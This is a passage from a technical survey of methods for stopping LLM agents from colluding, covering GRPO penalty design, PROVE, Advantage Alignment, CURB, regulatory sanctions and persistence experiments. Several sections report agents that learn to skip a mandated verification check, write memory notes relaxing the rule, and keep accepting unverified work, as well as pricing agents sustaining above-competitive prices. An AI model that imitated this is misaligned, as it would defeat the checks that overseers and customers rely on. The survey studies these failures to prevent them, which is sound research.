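In the same example of two sales pitches, the trainer now has the model write one extra pitch for each run and checks the extra pitches for harm instead of the original two. Each extra pitch is equally likely to be honest, with a penalty of 0, or exaggerated, with a penalty of 4.

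| Honest run's penalty | Exaggerated run's penalty | Rewards | Advantage of exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | −3 and −1 | +1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 and −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 and 3 | +3 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average advantage of exaggerating is +1, the same as without the penalty. Individual updates now range from −1 to +3, so the penalty adds noise without discouraging exaggeration.

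Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. With two runs per group, one of SEPO's published settings, the scaled advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the size of the difference in reward. Exaggeration gets +1 in three of the four cases and −1 in the other, for an average of +0.5. Without the penalty it would get +1 every time, so the penalty only slows the model's learning to exaggerate by about half.

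Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula that covers both failures. When a trainer subtracts a penalty with weight $\lambda$ before GRPO scales the reward, the penalty's effective weight is

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{penalty}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group. A shared penalty has no variation, so its effective weight is zero. A noisy penalty increases $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, which reduces the effective weight of the payoff.

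### Measuring harm in the credited run

A penalty works when the trainer measures it in the run whose actions receive the credit. In the sales example, the penalty is 0 for the honest run and 4 for the exaggerated run, so their rewards are 1 and −1. Exaggeration now has an advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely. SEPO could do the same by crediting the actions in its games against hostile and collusive opponents, instead of using those games only to compute a number.

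The two-firm quantity market shows what such a penalty could achieve. Add $w$ times the customers' surplus, $Q^2/2$, to each firm's reward. (This is equivalent to penalising the shortfall from a fixed benchmark, because the benchmark is the same in every run and cancels.) The slope of firm 1's reward with respect to its own output becomes $1 - 2q_1 - q_2 + wQ$, so competing firms each make

$$q = \frac{1}{3-2w}.$$

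With $w = 1/4$, each firm produces 0.4 instead of 1/3, and the price falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the firms instead collude perfectly on their new rewards, they maximise $Q(1-Q) + wQ^2$ and produce $1/(2-2w)$ in total. At the same weight, this is 2/3, the same output as under ordinary competition, so customers are no worse off with the cartel than they would be under ordinary competition. If $w$ exceeds 1/2, competing firms sell below cost. The trainer therefore has to know the market well enough to choose the weight.

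Girgis and colleagues adjust the penalty's weight during training instead of fixing it in advance. The trainer limits how often a run may break a rule, and the algorithm raises the weight when the model exceeds that limit and lowers it otherwise. They also scale the reward and each penalty separately before combining them, so that a noisy component doesn't change the others' weights. Every penalty measures what happened in the run being credited.

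They tested this on driving and on school mathematics problems, where the model was rewarded for short answers subject to a constraint on correctness. With a seven-billion-parameter model, 88.7% of answers were correct when they scaled the components separately and 73.1% when they scaled only the total. Separate scaling would not fix either version of SEPO's penalty, because a shared penalty would still be zero and scaling a penalty from unrelated games would only restore the noise to its full weight.

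Exploitability can also be scored in the credited run. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B the payoff table of a zero-sum game and asked it for both players' strategies. Without needing a pool of opponents, they calculated exactly how much either player could gain by switching to its best response, and rewarded the model's answer for keeping that gain small.

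After training on games with two or three actions per player, the model came close to equilibrium in 37% of games with five actions, averaged over three training runs, up from 2% before training. The method was unreliable, as the runs scored 58%, 40% and 14%. These figures count the best of four attempts. Training the model to imitate a solver's answers worked better, at 61%.

Nie and colleagues identify another way for GRPO's signal to cancel. Suppose the trainer scores one answer as both the row player's move and the column player's move, and puts both scores in the same group. In a zero-sum game the scores are $r$ and $-r$, so the group average is zero. The two advantages then push the answer's probability in opposite directions by the same amount, and the model learns nothing. Self-play avoids this if each player gives its own answer.

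### What SEPO training achieved

The published exploit scores measure how much hostile opponents gained over each model, so lower is better. The last column uses the checkpoint that Arumugam and colleagues selected.

| Game and model | Original | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma | 0.703 | 0.828 | 0.703 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
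| Auction, Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Simple negotiation, Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Simple negotiation, Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| Multi-item negotiation, Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Multi-item negotiation, Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker, Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn poker, Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

SEPO left the model less exploitable than the original in five of the ten cases and more exploitable in four. Gemma made a large gain in the multi-item negotiation, where its payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93 while its exploit score stayed low. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen became much harder to exploit and its payoff rose from 1.64 to 2.38.

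Arumugam and colleagues attribute these gains to the penalties, but they never trained a model on payoff alone. They compare SEPO only with the original model and with the model after imitation, yet their conclusion describes the outcomes as "unreachable by reward-only RL". Neither version of the penalty they describe can steer the model, so the gains more likely come from ordinary payoff training against a varied pool of opponents. Unless the code applies the penalties in some way the paper doesn't describe, training on payoff alone should do about as well.

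The only ablation of SEPO doesn't show what the penalty contributes, because both sets of runs included it. The ablation compared runs that scored whole games of the prisoner's dilemma with runs that scored each round. The exploit scores were 0.33 ± 0.02 and 0.312 ± 0.011, a difference no larger than the uncertainty. The score of 0.33 is reported to match the untrained model's, but the results table lists 0.703 for that model.

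#### Poker

The poker results appear to be the strongest because both models reached an exploit score of zero, but Qwen was probably not playing the Nash equilibrium. Gemma had already reached zero after imitation, before SEPO began. Qwen reached zero at step 75, which Arumugam and colleagues describe as convergence to the equilibrium. At that checkpoint, however, Qwen lost 0.267 chips per hand to its training opponents, while an equilibrium player loses at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand on average against any opponent. The difference is probably too large to be bad luck over the evaluation's 360 or so hands.

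Two scripts can't reveal every weakness. For example, a player that calls every bet with a queen or king and folds every jack wins a third of a chip per hand from an opponent that always bets. But an opponent that bets only with the king would take an extra chip whenever it bet and the player held the queen. With so few cards, an evaluator could estimate how often the model bets and calls in each situation and calculate the best counter-strategy, much as Nie and colleagues do for payoff tables.

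By the end of training, Qwen's exploit score had risen to 0.847, which was worse than before training. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to drift away from the reference model and advise monitoring exploitability throughout training. They picked the best checkpoint for each case, apparently by its evaluation scores, so the results in the SEPO column are probably somewhat optimistic.

#### Negotiation and auctions

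The main text reports only the negotiation game in which each model did better, the multi-item game for Gemma and the simple one for Qwen. An appendix reports the other two results, in which SEPO left both models easier to exploit than the originals. Arumugam and colleagues explain that Gemma had no room to improve in the simple game and that Qwen struggled with the answer format in the multi-item game. Even in the favourable cases, the breakdown rate fell only from 0.70 to 0.60 after SEPO.

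In the auction, every model had a negative overall safety score. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a Nash equilibrium against the opponent that always bids 3. But every finite game has an equilibrium, and there is always a best response to a fixed opponent. Against this one, the best response is to bid 3 when the item is worth 4 and to bid low when it is worth 2. The aggressive bidder pays 3 for an item worth 3 on average, so it only breaks even and poses little threat.

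#### Scores that don't add up

The safety score should be the objective $J$ itself, but the published numbers don't follow from the formula. In poker, the weights on collusion and externality are zero. Gemma's final payoff was 0.249 and its exploit score was zero, so its safety should be 0.249, but the published figure is −0.379. After imitation, every term was zero but the published safety was −0.931. For Gemma's auction result after SEPO, the terms other than collusion add up to +0.35, so the published score of −0.90 would require a collusion rate of 1.25, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1.

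Several descriptions also disagree with the results:

- The caption and text for the prisoner's dilemma give Gemma an exploit score of 0.625 at every stage and negative safety throughout. The table beside them gives 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703, with positive safety.
- Arumugam and colleagues call Gemma's multi-item result the only one with positive safety, which that table contradicts. They also call it the only negotiation result in which a model outscored its opponents overall, but Qwen did so in the same game before SEPO.
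- They state that imitation consistently makes models easier to exploit. It did so in six of the ten cases.
- The main text lists two runs per opponent, a reference-model penalty of 0.01 and answers of up to 256 tokens. The appendix lists four runs, 0.1 and 512 tokens.

Gemma's results have been taken as a sign that it didn't move towards tit-for-tat, but the disputed score of 0.625 is exactly what tit-for-tat would get against a rival that always defects. Tit-for-tat would lose by 5 points in the first of eight rounds and break even afterwards, for an average gap of 5/8.

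### When the harm is rare

A penalty measured in the right run can still fail if it is too small, and the necessary size may depend on something the trainer doesn't know. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, study this problem in agents that check each other's work. (They are a different team from the one that studied pretrained pricing policies.)

They use a game that Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang designed. Two agents play ten episodes together. In each, both solve a task and then decide whether to accept the other's answer. The rule is to accept only after receiving the partner's complete work log. In the main version, the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, while logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule requires them to reject.

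After each episode, the game tells the agents whether their verdicts matched the truth. The partner's answer is correct about 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule is usually told it was wrong. It records this in its memory, reinterprets the rule and starts accepting. The agents learn to break the rule within a single long interaction, without any change to their weights. Luo and colleagues count an episode as collusive when both agents accept without the log.

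This is a broad use of the word "collusion". Each agent expects a higher reward from accepting whatever its partner does, so the pair doesn't need to coordinate. But their two verdicts together defeat the check, so anyone relying on it receives unverified work.

Suppose a developer trains the agents to give correct verdicts and adds a penalty $\lambda$ for accepting bad work. An agent without the log earns +1 for accepting correct work and $-(1+\lambda)$ for accepting incorrect work. Rejecting earns −1 and +1 in those cases. If the partner is correct with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

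$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } 1 - 2p.$$

Rejecting pays better only when

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

When the partner is right 87% of the time ($p = 0.87$), the penalty must exceed about 11.4 for rejecting to earn more than accepting. With a penalty of 10, accepting earns −0.56 and rejecting −0.74, so the agent still learns to skip the check. The threshold rises to 36 when the partner is right 95% of the time and 196 at 99%, so a developer would have to raise the penalty as the agents improve.

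Large penalties for rare events also make the training signal uneven. If four runs each accept work that has an independent 87% chance of being correct, there is a 57% chance that none of them accepts anything bad. Most such groups would show no harm, and the rest would show very large harm.

### Rewarding the procedure

Luo and colleagues reward the agent for following the procedure instead of for being right. Their method, also called PROVE, gives each verdict one of these rewards:

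| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, partner's work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, partner's work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| Log didn't arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 at any value of $p$, so there is no weight to tune. Rejecting everything is not the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more. A program searches the messages for the log's text to check whether it arrived. During training, the agents still see the game's original feedback, and only the weight updates use the new reward.

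PROVE also rewards each model call separately. A verdict gets its own reward, and a message gets the average reward of the two verdicts it can affect. A private note at the end of an episode gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls that solve the agent's own task get +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each call's reward with the rewards for the same call in three other runs.

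PROVE avoids a problem with scoring whole runs. Suppose three runs each contain one improper acceptance and a fourth contains two, for total rewards of −1, −1, −1 and −2. The average is −1.25, so the first three have an advantage of +0.25, and GRPO reinforces everything in them, including the improper acceptance. PROVE penalises that acceptance if another run rejected at the same point. If all four runs accepted, every advantage at that point is zero, so PROVE can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every run.

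### Results of PROVE

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They then tested the final checkpoint on ten new task sequences, each run for the full ten episodes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accepted incorrect work | 10.5% | 0.5% |
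| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Ten untrained models from several developers colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same sequences, and Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 82%. The comparison favours the trained model because it had trained in this environment, but the results still show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily follow the rule better.

After four updates without credit for the agents' own tasks, the model solved 80.8% of its tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, in tests of six episodes. With that credit, it solved 86.7% and colluded in 8.3%. The same weights are used for working and checking, so training an agent only as a checker can make it worse at its own tasks.

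In the version where the message limit allowed the log through, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving it, about the same as before, so it had not simply learned to reject. But it also accepted work without the complete log in 33.0% of its verdicts, down from 47.5%. Some of these cases were counted only because the check was strict, since agents often sent the whole log in a slightly different text format. With a looser check, improper acceptances fell from 35.0% to 21.0% of verdicts.

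The training also remained effective when only one of the two agents had received it. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its untrained partner did so in 69.0%, close to its usual rate. This supports the view that each agent breaks the rule for its own reasons and not because of an understanding between the two. The improvement also carried over to a reworded rule and to halved or doubled message limits, with collusion at or below 1.7%.

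Most of the change came from how the agents responded to feedback. When told that a proper rejection was wrong, the original model wrote itself a note relaxing the rule in 78% of cases, and the trained model did so in 32%. With such a note, the original model accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, and the trained model 9%.

Luo and colleagues didn't train a model with either an outcome reward or a harm penalty, so the case against those methods rests on the algebra. They also used only one environment. In its main version, following the rule means rejecting a lot of correct work, which a developer would accept only if bad work did enough harm.

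PROVE also needs a rule that a program can check and that prevents the harm when agents follow it. There may be no such rule for pricing. A developer could forbid agents from using their rivals' prices and verify that agents never receive those prices, but in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues and by Arslan and colleagues, prices stayed above the competitive level even when agents couldn't see what their rivals charged.

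## Other remedies: teaching reciprocity and changing the market's rules

A developer can train agents to respond to each other in ways that make selfishness unprofitable, instead of penalising harm directly. This approach has worked well for trained language models in social dilemmas. It could be harmful in a market, because cartels also hold together by rewarding restraint and punishing greed. Regulators usually can't retrain a company's agents, but they can change the market's rules or which sellers take part.

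### Advantage Alignment

Reward-only training leaves the partner's losses out of the update. Advantage Alignment puts them back in, with a sign that depends on how the game has gone so far. Juan Duque and colleagues designed the method for small networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. Agent 1's action in round $t$ gets the credit

$$C^1_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k.$$

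Here $A^1_t$ is agent 1's ordinary advantage. Training on it alone produces greedy agents. The partner's advantage in the same round, $A^2_t$, is positive if the partner did better than in the comparison games. The sum combines agent 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent rounds, so it is positive if the game has gone well for agent 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the whole term.

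After a stretch of good results, the agent gets extra credit for helping its partner, and after a stretch of bad results it gets extra credit for hurting its partner. The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose actions that bring it high reward. If the agent helps its partner now, the partner's earlier actions become more rewarding, and the partner learns to take them more often.

Take one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards divided by 5, as in the experiments. The partner cooperates. In half of the comparison games agent 1 cooperates and both earn 3, and in the other half it defects and they earn 5 and 0. The averages are 4 for agent 1 and 1.5 for the partner. Ignoring later rounds, cooperating has an advantage of $(3-4)/5 = -0.2$ for agent 1 and $(3-1.5)/5 = +0.3$ for the partner. Let $S$ stand for the sum over earlier rounds:

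| | Ordinary credit | Credit if $S = +2$ | Credit if $S = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.20 | +0.07 | −0.47 |
| Defect | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.47 |

Ordinary training favours defection whatever happened before. With the extra term, training favours cooperation after a good history and defection after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat. It starts to favour cooperation when $S$ passes about 1.5, so it still favours defection after a short or only mildly good history.

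The extra term is a product, so it is also positive when both factors are negative. Piche and colleagues found that with too large a $\beta$, agents could increase the term by doing badly themselves. For each game, they used the smallest value that reliably moved agents away from greedy play, and these values ranged from 0.5 to 2. Training also requires both agents' rewards, so competing developers would have to share them, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

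### How well the trained agents cooperate

The table gives points per round, averaged over eight training runs, in Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game with messages. The sum-of-rewards agents count their partner's points as their own.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
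| Sum of rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but other agents can easily exploit them. Because they count a partner's gain as their own, they have no reason to stop giving to a partner that gives nothing back. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earn a lower joint payoff but are harder to exploit. They also exploit partners that never retaliate.

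The average of 41.6 includes two runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words during play drifted away from those used in training. The updates got worse, and the model stopped following the answer format.

Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent to maximize its own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent learned to cooperate, whereas an agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to exploit it. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

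The method did not transfer to another model family. All three runs with Olmo3 7B broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed answers, though Piche and colleagues reused the Qwen settings without tuning them. They also paired each Advantage Alignment agent only with a partner from the same training run, so we don't know whether agents from separate runs would cooperate. This matters for agents that will interact with others they weren't trained with.

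### Cooperation without access to the partner's rewards

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that varied training partners may be enough to produce cooperation. They trained small recurrent networks, not language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The network had to infer from play which opponent it was facing.

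The networks ended up cooperating with two different learning algorithms. They defected when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed strategies or gave the network its opponent's identity.

In the proposed explanation, a network that meets many kinds of partner learns to identify each one and switch to its best response within the game, which makes it open to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze such a network and trained a second one against it, the second learned to steer it into cooperating on unequal terms. When they trained two extortionists against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This last step was less reliable, and with one of the algorithms some runs fell back into mutual defection.

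Piche and colleagues mixed earlier copies of their language models into self-play, but the models still turned greedy. Earlier copies of an agent that is turning greedy may vary too little, whereas random strategies include many that reward cooperation. Language models already adapt to what they read in a prompt, so the method Weis and colleagues used might also work for them, but that study didn't test a language model.

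ShapeLLM, a method from Garcia Segura and colleagues, instead trains an agent to influence how its partner learns. It produced the agent that exploited a learning partner in the prisoner's dilemma. The partner updated its weights after each of five 20-round games, while the shaping agent saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its own only after all five games.

In the stag hunt, the same procedure got both agents to hunt stag, which ordinary training rarely did. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got cooperation only by changing the shaping agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The partner then earned 2.86 instead of 1. They also considered rewarding the shaping agent with the sum of both payoffs, but this would make the equilibrium one where the shaping agent cooperates and its partner defects. The sum-of-rewards agents have the same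 weakness. ShapeLLM makes an agent better at getting whatever its reward favours, which in a market could be a high price.

### Reciprocity between sellers

None of these games has customers. In the two-firm quantity market, let $w = \beta\gamma S$ be the weight that Advantage Alignment puts on the rival's profit. When both firms make $q$, an extra unit from firm 1 changes the rival's profit by $-q$, so the slope of firm 1's credit becomes $1 - 3q - wq$. It is zero at

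$$q = \frac{1}{3+w}.$$

With no history, $w = 0$ and the firms compete, producing 1/3 each. With $w = 1$ they produce 1/4 each, which is the cartel quantity. After a bad run $w$ is negative and they produce more than 1/3 each, which is a price war. The weight changes from round to round, so the formula gives only the direction of the pressure, not a forecast. The pressure is towards an enforced cartel, in which the threat of punishment keeps firms restrained.

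The training objective therefore has to include a term for people outside the game. Suppose each firm's credit also includes $\mu$ times the customers' surplus, measured in the same run. Each firm's quantity becomes $1/(3 + w - 2\mu)$, so $\mu$ has to be half of $w$ just to restore ordinary competition. A sum of rewards likewise has to include the customers' surplus. A developer could instead teach reciprocity only in games without outsiders, but nobody knows whether an agent trained that way would also reciprocate when setting prices.

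### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja take the opposite approach with a method called CURB, which penalises a seller for treating a rival differently after the rival has cheated. In their experiments, a price below the recent median counts as cheating. Let $\pi(a \mid D)$ be the probability that the seller charges $a$ after the rival cheats, and $\pi(a \mid C)$ the probability otherwise. The penalty is

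$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a\mid D)-\pi(a\mid C)\right|.$$

The distance is 0 for a seller that ignores its rival and 1 for a seller whose two sets of prices never overlap. It doesn't depend on the size of the response. A seller that always answers a cut by lowering its price one step can score 1, as can one that starts a price war, so CURB can penalise ordinary competitive responses as heavily as punishment. Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma also scores 1, so CURB would penalise what Advantage Alignment teaches. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that the designer can define cheating so that only harmful coordination counts, but the designer then has to know which coordination is harmful.

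Two sellers that ignore each other could still both charge the monopoly price. CURB therefore also gives each seller made-up experiences in which it undercuts its rival and nothing bad follows.

With table-based Q-learners in the standard pricing game, the profit index fell from 0.88 to 0.003 at $\lambda = 0.2$. The penalty alone produced part of this drop, and the made-up experiences alone produced almost none of it. With three sellers, the method needed $\lambda = 0.5$. CURB also reduced collusion among sellers that chose quantities and among deep Q-networks. Sivachandran and Paleja did not test language models.

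They also offer a proof that, with a large enough $\lambda$, learning cannot settle on a cartel based on threats. The proof compares the seller's current penalty with the zero penalty it would incur under a different policy, but Q-learning as they describe it never makes that comparison. The distance depends on the whole policy, so the seller incurs the same penalty whichever price it charges. Suppose that after a rival's cut, the table's entries are 10 for a price war and 9 for carrying on. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 0.2 every period eventually lowers both entries by $0.2/0.05 = 4$, to 6 and 5, so the price war still ranks first.

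The experiments may have worked for a different reason. Each update lowers only the entry the seller has just used, which makes neglected prices look better and keeps the seller experimenting. GRPO would not have this effect, because the penalty would cancel out, as SEPO's shared penalty does. A trainer of language models would have to penalise each reply individually, for instance based on how far it goes beyond a best response to the rival's price cut.

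### A ban, a warning and a fine

Writing "do not collude" into the prompt is the simplest remedy, but in one large comparison it had almost no effect. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (January 2026) tested it in the market where Lin and colleagues had seen pairs of firms divide two goods between them. They ran each set of rules 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. They prompted the models without training them.

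One set of runs had no rule. In another, the prompt forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division and applied public sanctions: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then suspension from the market. Firms could earn back good standing, and they read their current status each round.

| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Public sanctions |
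|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the highest score | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The ban raised it for GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60.

The collusion score measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each good's market is. The monitoring program looks for the same things, so the firms paid fines for the behaviour that the score measures. Specialisation isn't always harmful, and a fine for it can push a firm back into making the good that costs it more to produce. The reported results don't include prices or customers' surplus, and the lower profit partly reflects the sanctions themselves. The sanctions clearly changed the firms' behaviour, but it is less clear whether customers gained.

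*Institutional AI* gives a condition for when sanctions should deter a firm. If $p$ is the chance that a sanction follows, $S$ its expected cost and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit per round from colluding, the condition is

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

In the two-firm quantity market, collusion raises each firm's profit by about 0.014 per period. If the chance of a sanction is 50%, the condition requires the sanction to cost a firm 0.028, a quarter of its competitive profit per period. But a firm keeps colluding until a sanction takes effect, which in the experiment first happened around round five. Five rounds of extra profit come to 0.07, so at the same odds the sanction should cost about 0.14, which is more than one period's competitive profit.

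A warning did somewhat better than a ban in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026). The study put DeepSeek-V3.1, again prompted rather than trained, into the two-firm pricing game of Fish and colleagues. One remedy warned agents that an antitrust regulator was watching and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. A second subtracted expected damages from each firm's profit without telling the agents why. A third added a seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52. The table shows results for the prompt that discourages unprofitable experiments, with seven runs per row.

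| | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 |

Rewording the goal had a larger effect than the warning. Under the other prompt, which mentions that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.17 with no remedy. However, a company that writes its own prompts could also reword them to favor higher prices.

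Adding a third seller led to the lowest prices, partly because ordinary competition lowers the competitive price for the other two from 1.47 to 1.39. The index in the last row accounts for this. But a regulator usually can't add a seller to a market, and prices below the competitive level may not last.

The damages are based on a running total of past overcharges, which decays by 10% each period. The share that a firm pays rises with average prices over the last 25 periods. At a steady monopoly price, each firm pays about 16 of its profit of 33.8, which leaves it with less than the 22.3 it would earn under competition. At a price of 1.65, though, it pays only about 2 of 28.9, so two firms that settled there would still earn a fifth more than under competition. Garra's agents didn't find this milder form of collusion, but more capable agents might.

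### Changing partners

An operator that runs many markets could also keep moving agents between them. This lowered the profits of table-based sellers in the partner experiment by Arslan and colleagues. Of the changes to the setting described here, it is the only one tested on language models trained by reinforcement learning, but those models barely colluded in the first place.

Mixing models from different developers looks no more dependable. In the ungoverned runs of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, mixed pairs scored between 2.93 and 3.60, and pairs of the same model scored between 2.80 and 3.20. Lee's results in four-firm markets were similar.

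All these remedies assume that behaviour will change once its cause or its partner is gone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) tested that assumption with the verification game from the PROVE experiments. In this game, the complete log never arrives, but the reward favours accepting the other agent's work anyway. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved the history, and resumed play from it under different conditions. The test used 15 histories for each of three prompted models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

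| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards end, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, rewards end | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, rewards end | 0% | 0% | 0% |

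It is striking that most agents kept accepting despite the penalty. A correct verdict earns only 10 points, so with the penalty, accepting can earn at most 0, while rejecting can't earn less than 0. However, the agents had only four episodes to notice this.

The zeros for new partners arose because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When rewards continued, joint acceptance returned faster in pairs with a remaining colluder than it emerged in pairs of fresh agents for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. Fresh DeepSeek pairs started colluding too quickly for a difference to show. Even when the newcomer came from another developer, joint acceptance returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

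An agent that keeps breaking a rule alone, for no reward, is following a habit more than an understanding with its partner. By the gains-and-losses definition it has stopped colluding, although anyone relying on its checks is no better off. Removing the cause ended the behaviour at once. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

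Price collusion may be less persistent. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts less when Tran and Yu changed only the sentence stating its goal. Cahyono also tested two market games, but fresh agents didn't start out competitive in them, so there was no baseline for telling persistence from inertia. The sample of histories also excluded pairs that were slow to collude, and those pairs might have stopped colluding sooner.

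Wiping the memory worked because everything these agents had learned was in their prompts. Tran and Yu's trained sellers had their price-matching rule in their weights, which a memory wipe would not change.

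## Three or more agents: estimating which groups gain at others' expense

Most of the games and markets described so far had two agents, so only one group could collude. Three agents can form four groups of two or more, and checking the agents two at a time can give the wrong answer.

### Three firms, checked in pairs

When a third firm joins the quantity market, the price is still 1 minus total output, and production still costs nothing. Firm 1's profit is highest when $1 - 2q_1 - q_2 - q_3 = 0$. The other two firms have matching equations, and all three conditions hold only when each firm produces 1/4. The price is then 1/4 and each firm earns 0.0625.

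If firms 1 and 2 act as a single owner would, the market again has two independent sellers. The pair makes 1/3 in total, or 1/6 each, and firm 3 makes 1/3. In a cartel of all three, each firm would also make 1/6.

| | Quantities | Firms 1 and 2 earn (each) | Firm 3 earns | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.281 |
| Firms 1 and 2 collude, firm 3 adjusts | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.0556 | 0.1111 | 0.222 |
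| Firms 1 and 2 collude, firm 3 stays at 1/4 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/4 | 0.0694 | 0.1042 | 0.170 |
| All three collude | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.125 |

If firm 3 adjusts, the pair loses money by colluding, because firm 3 expands to replace much of the output the pair cuts. Economists call this the merger paradox. A test for profitable pairs would therefore flag none of the three pairs, although the three firms together can raise their profits by a third.

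The unprofitable pair still harms customers, who lose 0.059. Firm 3 is also outside the arrangement, but its profit rises by more than three quarters. A rule that treats whoever gains as a colluder would flag firm 3, which has only responded to its rivals, and miss the two firms that are holding back output.

The verdict on the pair also depends on what the auditor assumes about firm 3. Each member of the pair gains 0.0069 if firm 3 stays at 1/4 and loses exactly that amount if firm 3 adjusts.

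Groups can also change from one period to the next. Suppose the three firms take turns producing more, so that in each period one produces 1/3 and the other two produce 1/6 each. The two that produce less earn less than under competition in that period, but over a full cycle each firm averages 0.0741 per period, 19% more than under competition. An auditor who checks each period separately would see a different pair earning less than under competition each time, and might miss that all three firms gain over the cycle.

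### Coalition gain and outside harm

A coalition is any group of two or more agents whose actions an auditor considers together. To measure what a coalition gains, the auditor needs a reference policy for each agent, meaning a policy that stands for acceptable behaviour. Write $\pi$ for the policies that the agents actually use and $\rho$ for the reference policies. Let $(\rho_S, \pi_{-S})$ be the situation in which the members of coalition $S$ switch to their reference policies and everyone else carries on as before. The coalition's gain and the harm to outsiders are then

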